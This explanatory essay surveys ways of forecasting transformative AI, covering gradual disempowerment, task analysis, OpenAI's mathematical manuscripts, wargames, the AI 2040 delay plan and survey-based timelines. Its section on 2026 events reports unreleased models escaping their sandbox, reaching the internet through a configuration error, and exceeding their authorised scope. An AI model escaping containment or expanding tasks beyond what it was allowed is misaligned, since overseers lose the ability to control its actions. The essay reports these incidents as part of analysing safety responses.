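People could lose control of society on this path without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this might happen. Companies use AI to replace workers, and then managers. AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. Governments come to rely on AI for administration, and collect more revenue from AI companies than from wages. Institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.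 As that need fades, institutions face less pressure to listen to people, even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts leave out how people would react. In them, he says, feedback loops only make the problem worse, and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people form movements, governments choose different policies, and users may become attached to AI or rebel against it. Fear of powerful AI could also cause a political crisis before such AI exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity".

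The criticism is fair, and there is already some evidence for it, since local opposition has stopped some American data centres. In the extreme economic scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, which would also give people strong reasons to object. Labour would still receive 45% of national income, so people could still exert pressure through strikes and votes.

However, a reaction might not restore human influence. Jedlička himself points out that social conflict could have several outcomes, and that a frightened government might concentrate power instead of sharing it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies that resistance becomes harder with time, since a strike achieves little once the employer no longer needs the strikers. The critique therefore makes a smooth decline in human influence seem less likely, but that influence could still decline after a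 failed revolt.

### What would distinguish this path from one led by a single system?

Economic statistics can show how fast AI is spreading, but not whether one system or many are responsible. In Anton Korinek and colleagues' model, AI would do about 2% of American work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly capability, diffusion and productivity are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

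How much preparation each new use requires would be more revealing. If many systems are driving the change, AI should do a much larger share of work than it does now while the best individual models still fail to complete most demanding professional tasks from start to finish. Gains would arrive industry by industry, as companies built and tested products for each. A single general system would instead learn an unfamiliar job much as a new employee does, and specialised products in many industries would lose customers to it at about the same time.

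Researchers could also compare the two directly by giving a team of specialised agents and one general agent the same long projects and the same budget. If the team stayed ahead through several generations of models, that would support the collective path. A lead that shrank with each generation would suggest that the team was a temporary way around the limits of individual models.

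## What new applications could follow, and how can they be foreseen?

An application is a particular use of AI that people come to rely on, such as a tutoring service or a warehouse robot. Applications are harder to foresee than capabilities because, besides needing a capable system, each one has to cost less than the alternative, fail rarely enough and satisfy regulators, and it may depend on other inventions. Experts in the 2020 Delphi study gave the question about new applications the lowest feasibility score of the four questions on scenarios.

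Driverless cars show how much the other conditions matter. In 2007, six driverless cars finished an American military research contest on mock city streets. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public only in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In between, engineers needed better sensors, detailed maps and ways to handle rare events, and states had to write rules. A forecaster who recognised the capability in 2007 could still have got the date wrong, and might have expected private cars before taxis.

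The list of applications also keeps changing. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave self-driving cars, synthetic media and personalised medicine as examples. Their examples did not include AI that writes software, which is now a major commercial use.

### Task analysis

Analysts can break an occupation into tasks and judge which of them a given capability covers. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford published the best-known estimate of this kind in 2013. Machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend those labels to 702 occupations, based on nine features such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They concluded that 47% of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

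In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues used surveys of what individual workers do and estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 OECD countries could be automated, a much smaller share than earlier work had found. People with the same job title do different tasks, and most jobs include some that are hard to automate.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up worse than their total. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation, software developers 4% and mathematicians 5%. Restaurants still employ cooks, while language models have become strong at software and mathematics.

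In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated work tasks and estimated that a language model alone could let workers do about 15% of them much faster at the same quality. With software built around the model, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. Most of the predicted effect therefore depended on software that others had yet to invent.

Newer evaluations test AI systems on the tasks themselves instead of estimating what the systems could do. In OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, professionals in 44 occupations compared AI work with an expert's without knowing which was which. The best model matched or beat the expert in nearly half of the comparisons. A month later, the Remote Labor Index gave agents whole freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard. Both figures are a year old, but the gap between them is still informative because GDPval supplied clear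 instructions and the necessary files, whereas a freelancer has to handle everything between the brief and the finished product. Task analysis is a good way to identify where applications might appear, but it does not reliably predict when they will.

### Text mining

Papers and patents can reveal what researchers and companies are working on before any product exists. Analysts count how often terms appear, both separately and together. A sudden rise in patents that mention both language models and surgical robots, for example, would suggest that companies expect a market.

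In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues tried to predict which research concepts scientists would combine next, using a network of over 64,000 concepts built from more than 100,000 papers. *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power* (Valente, 2022) describes Science4Cast, a 2021 contest on the same problem. Entrants received a network of concepts from the AI literature of 1994 to 2017, in which two concepts were linked if they had appeared together in a title or abstract. They had to predict which unlinked pairs would appear together in later papers.

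Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods and found that those using carefully chosen features of the network beat those that learned everything from the data. The best contest entries had an AUC of roughly 0.9, which means that they ranked a pair that later became linked above a pair that did not about 90% of the time.

That accuracy is impressive, but it doesn't produce a short list of future inventions, because 64,719 concepts form about 2.1 billion pairs. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unlinked pairs will become linked, and that the method flags 70% of those and 10% of the rest. Only about 0.7% of the flagged pairs will become linked. This is seven times better than chance, and the highest-ranked pairs should do better still, but people would have to sift the results. A link also means only that someone wrote about two ideas together, not that the combination worked. And no network of existing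 concepts could include "chain-of-thought prompting" before researchers had thought of it.

#### Language models as forecasters

Language models can judge more directly whether an idea will work. In a 2024 study, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on benchmarks. On a set of language-processing ideas, it was right 64% of the time, while experts did no better than chance.

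In October 2025, superforecasters still predicted world events more accurately than the best model on a test called ForecastBench, with an error score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101. The answers to all of these tests arrive soon or already exist, so the tests offer little evidence about whether a model could foresee an application ten years away. The success of such an application depends on prices and laws as well as on the idea.

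### Threshold analysis

An analyst can also start from a possible use and calculate the price or reliability at which it becomes worthwhile. Suppose a job has 20 steps and any mistake spoils it. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 36% of jobs (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes about 82% (0.99²⁰). A four-point gain per step, which might look minor on a benchmark, more than doubles the number of completed jobs.

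Whether 36% is enough depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a person charges $100 for the job, an AI attempt costs $5, and the person does the job whenever the AI fails.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Success rate needed to save money | Expected cost at 36% | Expected cost at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10% | $74 | $28 |
| $40 | 45% | $109 | $63 |

Even the unreliable agent saves money when its work is cheap to check, but it raises the cost of the job when checks are expensive. If nobody checks and each failure does $10,000 of damage, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time to save money, which allows about one error in 2,000 steps. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents catch some of their own mistakes. Still, the figures suggest that applications will come early where a computer can check the work and late where mistakes hurt people.

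### Software

Software is the easiest work to check, because one program can test another. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's estimates for the same period were many hours, but at a 50% success rate, and people still dispute which figure better describes useful work. Bengio and colleagues also found that AI systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, the weakness described in the 20-step example.

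The missing step is finding out what the customer needs. Tests cover only what somebody thought to specify, and small organisations rarely write specifications. An agent that could ask the right questions, notice mistaken requirements and maintain what it built would make custom software affordable for a village clinic or a family farm.

Security audits depend more on price. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview. That is cheap for a cipher that protects millions of people but far too expensive for one shop's website. If costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed AI workload, the same search would cost $1,000 in a little over three years, which many companies could afford.

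### Scientific and mathematical research

#### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, produced by an unreleased model. According to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model made reportable progress on roughly one problem in eleven. If failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones, each success took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

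Most of the manuscripts still await expert review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributed the withdrawals to a sign error and said the company also revised fourteen other manuscripts. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, which a computer can check. The same article reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland also doubts OpenAI's account of how easily the model found the results. He told Scientific American that people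 should treat claims of success from a single prompt as unverified until others can replicate them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

A Lean proof can confirm a theorem without confirming the paper that explains it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version. At one point the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean proof needs five, because the two use different arguments. They also gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about a cubic equation and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a correct proof, so the check succeeded even though the original argument was wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs,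 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

A formal proof can also establish less than claimed. In October, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the terms of the Millennium Prize explicitly exclude.

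Above all, mathematicians lack explanations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human understood it yet. Some results are useful anyway. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes a number theorist whose work became simpler thanks to OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, although he doubts that anyone understands the proof. It also relays a report that researchers have verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. That would be a historic result, but this account is third-hand.

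The nearest application is using AI to prove that a chip or a flight-control program meets its specification, because engineers could rely on the result by understanding only the specification, without reading the proof. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) predicts faster discoveries in medicine and engineering, but these would take more steps. For instance, OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis reopens the question of how quickly computers can solve some hard problems, though someone would still have to find an algorithm that is faster in practice.

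#### The disputed enzyme system

In biology, laboratory work is the bottleneck. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that AI agents had made a discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial system that became the basis of gene editing. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that over 21 hours, 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for unusual forms of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

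Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively in that research, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had shared its work with the model. If the agents drew on his work in any way, the case is much weaker evidence that they can make discoveries alone. The dispute doesn't affect whether the enzyme is useful. Nobody knows whether it is, because Anthropic has not established what the system does or published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

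The possible application is a new gene-editing tool, and then medicines based on it. The remaining steps may resemble those for CRISPR. Scientists first noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and turned the system into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. AI might greatly shorten the time from discovery to tool. It would help less with the time from tool to medicine, much of which was taken up by trials in patients in CRISPR's case.

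### Personal services

Personal services such as health advice, tutoring and legal help already have a vast potential market. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. A knowledgeable system may still be a poor adviser. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who did not use them. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

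The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But two things are still missing: a chatbot that reliably gets the facts out of a worried person, and a company or doctor willing to accept liability when the advice is wrong. If both existed, a cheap health adviser would follow, and probably similar services for tax and benefits. Health advisers might be worth most where doctors are scarce, but Bengio and colleagues think that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

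### Robots in homes and factories

Factories are easier for robots than homes because the owner can control the surroundings. In February 2026, BMW reported that a humanoid robot made by Figure had placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours during a trial in South Carolina. Fortune had earlier reported that Figure exaggerated the scale of the project, which Figure denied.

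At 72 parts an hour, a robot that places 99% of parts correctly makes about seven mistakes in a ten-hour shift, so someone has to stay nearby. At 99.9% it makes fewer than one, and one person could look after many robots. Factory robots still need this last gain in reliability and the ability to learn a new job in days. Small manufacturers that can't afford a custom production line could then automate short runs of many different products.

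A home robot has to cope with pets, children and furniture that gets moved, and it has to be worth its price. In October 2025 the company 1X offered its home robot for $499 a month, with remote human operators to help with unfamiliar chores. If a cleaner charges $30 an hour, the robot has to save about 17 hours of cleaning a month to pay for itself. It probably won't save that much unless it can handle unfamiliar objects dependably, which would also reduce the need for operators, whose wages would otherwise keep the price up. The most valuable application of a robot with that ability might be helping frail people who want to stay at home, though lifting a person requires far higher reliability than folding towels.

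### Which of these would be transformative?

Two of these fields could produce an application that meets Karnofsky's definition on its own. One is a system that does science in many fields, from choosing the question to finishing the experiment. A new editing tool or a thousand theorems would fall far short of the definition. The other is a general-purpose robot that does most physical work at a competitive price. It could meet the definition because farming, building, cleaning and care employ a large share of the world's workers. Robots that do a few factory jobs would only continue a decades-old trend.

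Custom software and personal services would probably be transformative only in combination with other applications. Either could change daily life a lot, as the internet did, without changing the pace of economic growth as much as the industrial revolution did. Combining applications is also the most likely way to supply the missing steps. Laboratory robots could carry out experiments for AI biologists, and coding agents could write the software that robots need for each new task. A forecaster who studies each field separately could therefore miss the most important applications, and should watch for early products that join two fields, such as a laboratory in which AI agents both plan the experiments and run the machines.

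## How could companies and governments change the path?

Trends in compute and capability continue only while people keep paying for them and nobody stops them. Companies and governments can pause after an accident or spend more after a rival succeeds. Even a scenario can change what people do. JD Vance, the American vice-president, has read *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how soon a capability would arrive under different investment or diplomatic choices. An official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

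A policy can affect a path in three ways:

- **Delay:** The same systems arrive later, for example because a government limits the size of training runs.
- **Different leaders:** Another company or country builds the most advanced systems. The United States restricts chip exports to China partly to keep its own companies ahead.
- **A different kind of system:** Developers build AI that works differently, such as models whose reasoning people can read.

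A policy meant to cause delay can also change who leads. Suppose one company would reach a milestone in 24 months and its closest rival in 26. If the leader pauses for six months, the rival gets there first, and the milestone arrives only two months late. If only the leader pauses, the delay can't exceed its lead, unless the rival depends on the leader's work. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies depend on American progress, and that slowing the United States would therefore slow China too.

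### Role-playing exercises

In some role-playing exercises, people act as companies and governments and decide what to do as AI develops. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*. Three facilitators ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of nearly 200 hours.

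Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree" that shows which advances lead to which. The top of the tree is AI as transformative as the steam engine or farming, either as an agent with goals or as a set of services of the kind Drexler describes. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others chose, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for money, diplomatic influence, military strength and cyber power.

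Most of the games described in the preprint *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, while five games at conferences had 20 to 60. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. The preprint's list of groups has no category for governments, although half of the roles in the game are governments.

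Several patterns recurred:

- **Races:** When companies publish their research, they almost always race. They urge governments to take safety seriously but put most of their own effort into capabilities until the end.
- **Blocs:** The Chinese company and government act almost as one team. American companies usually side with their government too, but deceive it more often.
- **Theft:** Teams very often steal model weights (the parameters of a trained model) or research secrets, which can overturn the race in the last turn.
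- **Attacks on the leader:** In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader from finishing.
- **Fights over chips:** In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. Disruption of this kind slows AI progress without stopping it.
- **Late policy:** Governments mostly respond to problems that have already appeared. The game's score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
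- **Broken agreements:** Few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one does, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply, and usually at least one cheats.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered teams the choice to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, and no team took it. But some players agreed to pause before anyone had reached that level, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

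#### Why the games yield no probabilities

The patterns partly reflect the rules, because the designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also set AI progress to be faster than they expected in reality, although they later found the faster speed surprisingly accurate. The three facilitators had helped to design the game and filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe or North America, and many were already interested in AI risk. The format may also partly explain the refusal to delay, because a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit.

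The safety roll shows why the results should not be read as probabilities. Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If a system is safe on a roll of 3 or more on a six-sided die, the world avoids a bad ending 67% of the time with one deploying team, 44% with two and 30% with three. Each extra deploying team would add risk under many dice rules, but these percentages depend on this particular rule.

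Games are more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for showing that it would work. If players quickly discover a way to cheat on an agreement, real governments might discover it too. Surviving a game is much weaker evidence for a plan, since the players may have missed the move that would break it.

#### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the 1990s to study nuclear proliferation and attacks on computer networks, and has since applied the format to AGI. Participants advise on a crisis as though they were senior officials, then return to the present and discuss what preparation would have helped. In the AGI exercises, their advice depended on how they defined human-level AI. An official who imagines a very productive tool might want to build more of it, while one who imagines an agent with its own goals might want to contain it. Their apparent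 disagreement about policy would actually be about what the system is.

### AI 2040: a scenario of deliberate delay

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*. It describes Plan A, the course its six authors think governments should take. They present the plan as a recommendation and its later effects as predictions. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI can take over AI research. The deal delays superintelligence from about 2030 until 2040.

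The deal has four principles:

- Governments ban the rapid intelligence explosions that automated research could cause.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has built since it began. It could do so through remote "kill switches", or because the new data centres stand in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

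Since neither government trusts the other, the plan depends on inspection. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that both can audit. *AI 2040* estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

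Under the Plan A deal, AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, then stop at the level of top human experts while vast numbers of AI researchers worked on alignment. The economy would grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by 2036–37. Plan A would therefore delay superintelligence, but transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense would still arrive in the early 2030s. The deal would also change who leads AI development and what kind of AI they build.

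#### What has to go right

The plan assumes that AI is close to automating its own research, that China would accept the deal and that inspections would work. It also assumes that alignment is too hard to solve in a few months but can be solved in about a decade with AI's help. The authors stipulate that the American government makes wise decisions, although they try to have other countries behave realistically.

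They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. He has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. In the discussion of blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone apparently from the team estimates a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade before 2040. Together, these figures imply a 2.5–10% chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it intact until 2040.

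#### Objections

The deal could make a later race faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, the race would restart with 10,000 times as much compute. The proposed answer is to destroy the new data centres, but governments would have to do this during a crisis, when most of the economy depended on those centres.

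The two governments may also find no terms that both can accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a deal would attract Beijing if it offered access to American research and time to catch up, but that Washington would probably reject it for those same reasons. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Good inspections wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about relative power rather than cheating.

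*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments could monitor and destroy each other's compute, but barely explains how they would decide which uses to allow. In the discussion of the post, a member of the team replied that openness and the threat of destruction would already improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals. The reply does not explain how governments would settle disputes over which uses to allow, which they would need to do every time companies wanted to train a more capable model.

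For now, the plan mainly concerns chips in enormous data centres, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the fear that governments would have to watch everyone who owns a computer. But Alexander concedes that preventing dangerous AI on much cheaper hardware could eventually require measures that seem authoritarian. This is one reason the authors don't want the delay to last for many decades.

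Many critics simply doubt that superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz disagrees with them, but accepts that anyone who holds that view should oppose Plan A.

### What happened in 2026?

Companies and governments took several steps in 2026 that could have changed the path. Most did not slow progress, and the longest interruption lasted weeks.

| Event | Rate of progress | Direction | How long the effect lasted |
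|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Slightly slower | More resources for safety | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's August pause | No visible change | Less training in risky environments | Several weeks |
| Amodei's call, 12 September | No change | Outside evaluators, if companies keep their promises | Not yet clear |
| OpenAI's September pause | Slightly slower | Stricter isolation of agents in training | 11 days, but the new security outlasted the pause |
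| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Later public release | Unclear | About two to seven weeks |
| White House accord, 29 September | No change | More auditing, if companies comply | Not yet clear |
| US–China talks | No change | No visible change | None so far |

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI first paused training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During this pause, OpenAI had agents try to escape, and they found several ways out, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes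 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked.

The two pauses add up to 25 days. If time horizons double every four months and OpenAI made no progress during those days, its models' time horizon would be about 13% shorter than without the pauses. The real loss was probably smaller, because other research could continue. The security changes may matter more, since they affect every later training run.

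Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, but it still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither promise limited how fast the companies could develop AI.

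Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, but complaints that it expands tasks without being asked suggest that the delay may not have fixed the underlying problem.

The White House accord commits six technology companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. In the same week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover testing methods, human control and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay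 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These are modest steps compared with Plan A, which would require the two countries to control chips jointly and inspect each other's data centres.

### Does competition rule out a long delay?

Competition gives every developer a reason to keep going. No company is far enough ahead to stop for long without losing its place, and investors expect a return. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even *AI 2040* does not expect the winner of a race to slow down alone.

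The strength of this pressure depends on how dangerous each side thinks a race would be. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a joint pause at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. If it secretly breaks the pause and wins, the expected value is 100 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that its rushed AI causes a catastrophe. Cheating beats the pause only if p is below 40%. A government that thinks the risk is higher has reason to comply even if nobody could catch it cheating, while one that thinks the risk is lower will comply only if inspectors would probably notice. Either might still race if it expects the other side to cheat, because pausing would then mean losing without removing the danger.

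The events of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. OpenAI stopped training twice without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It also held back a finished model over safety concerns, which no team had done with its most advanced AI in 43 games. But the pauses were short, and both followed incidents that threatened the company itself. They show that a developer will stop for weeks to repair a dangerous fault, but not that it would give up years of revenue because of a risk it can't yet observe.

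Rival governments have also restrained themselves. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, although Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that a crisis can quickly make extreme measures acceptable, as when governments closed much of the economy during the Covid pandemic. A serious AI disaster might make a long pause acceptable. Without such a disaster, or an agreement much more ambitious than those now under discussion, companies and governments are more likely to change who leads in AI and how it is built than to delay it by years.

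## How are probabilities assigned to scenarios?

AI has never transformed a society, so nobody can work out the probability of a scenario by counting past cases. The probability expresses how strongly someone expects the scenario, and its credibility depends on what that person knows and how they reached the number. Most published figures come from AI researchers, people with good forecasting records, or models.

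### What each source can support

AI researchers know what present systems can do and which problems remain, but they have no track record of predicting human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were writing, although the dataset was small. A survey of researchers is therefore good evidence of what the field believes and how its beliefs are changing, but weaker evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

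Superforecasters have a track record, as do prediction platforms such as Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts and scores them. Metaculus has been well calibrated, meaning events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But good results on short-term questions may not carry over to transformative AI. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated the risks of AI for months and still disagreed widely. Real-money markets have a further problem with distant dates, since a bet on 2050 ties up the money until then.

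Models show what follows from a set of assumptions. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of training compute with estimates of the human brain's computing capacity and got a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. With newer data, models of this kind give a date of about 2030. However, estimates of the brain's capacity differ enormously, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can shift the answer by decades. Probabilities from milestone graphs and the AI Futures Model also depend on uncertain inputs. In 2025, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast to later dates, but its November 2026 update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

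The huge sums that technology companies spend on data centres, which some people also treat as a forecast, show that executives take very capable AI seriously, but not how likely they think it is. A company that would get back 20 times its investment if it succeeded breaks even on average at a 5% chance of success, and it may also invest because it fears that a rival will succeed first.

### A survey with five levels of automation

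In summer 2018, Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University surveyed people at three AI conferences. They approached attendees at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. Of these, 119 came from two large general conferences in Stockholm and 45 from a conference in Prague on human-level AI.

The researchers counted AI as transformative if it replaced people in at least half of economically useful work, which is close to the second of Karnofsky's three descriptions. They left the term out of the questionnaire and asked when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. For 90% and 99%, they asked separately about many narrow systems together and about a single broadly capable system. Participants gave the number of years until they thought the chance of each would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.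 The table converts the median answers into calendar years.

| Share of paid tasks | Kind of system | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many narrow systems | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| 90% | Many narrow systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90% | One broad system | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| 99% | Many narrow systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99% | One broad system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

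The date depends on the level chosen, from 2028 for half of all tasks to 2068 for nearly all of them. Participants expected many narrow systems to reach the 90% level about eight years before a single general system, so they took the collective path seriously. The median participant thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018. Employers were using it for far less, so participants were evidently judging what was technically possible.

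The forecast also depends on how researchers combine the answers. When participants estimated how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of one system that does 99% of tasks, the median answer was 50 years but the mean was 106, because a few very late answers raised the mean. Fifteen participants gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers read as "never". People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. They may have understood the subject better, or they may have chosen it because they were already optimistic.

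### Current estimates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the repeat survey replied, and that the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

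The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives more recent figures, from a panel that answers questions every month. Metaculus updates its forecast continuously. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By late July, its list of questions showed October 2032.

| Source | Date of answers | What has to happen | 50% date |
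|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
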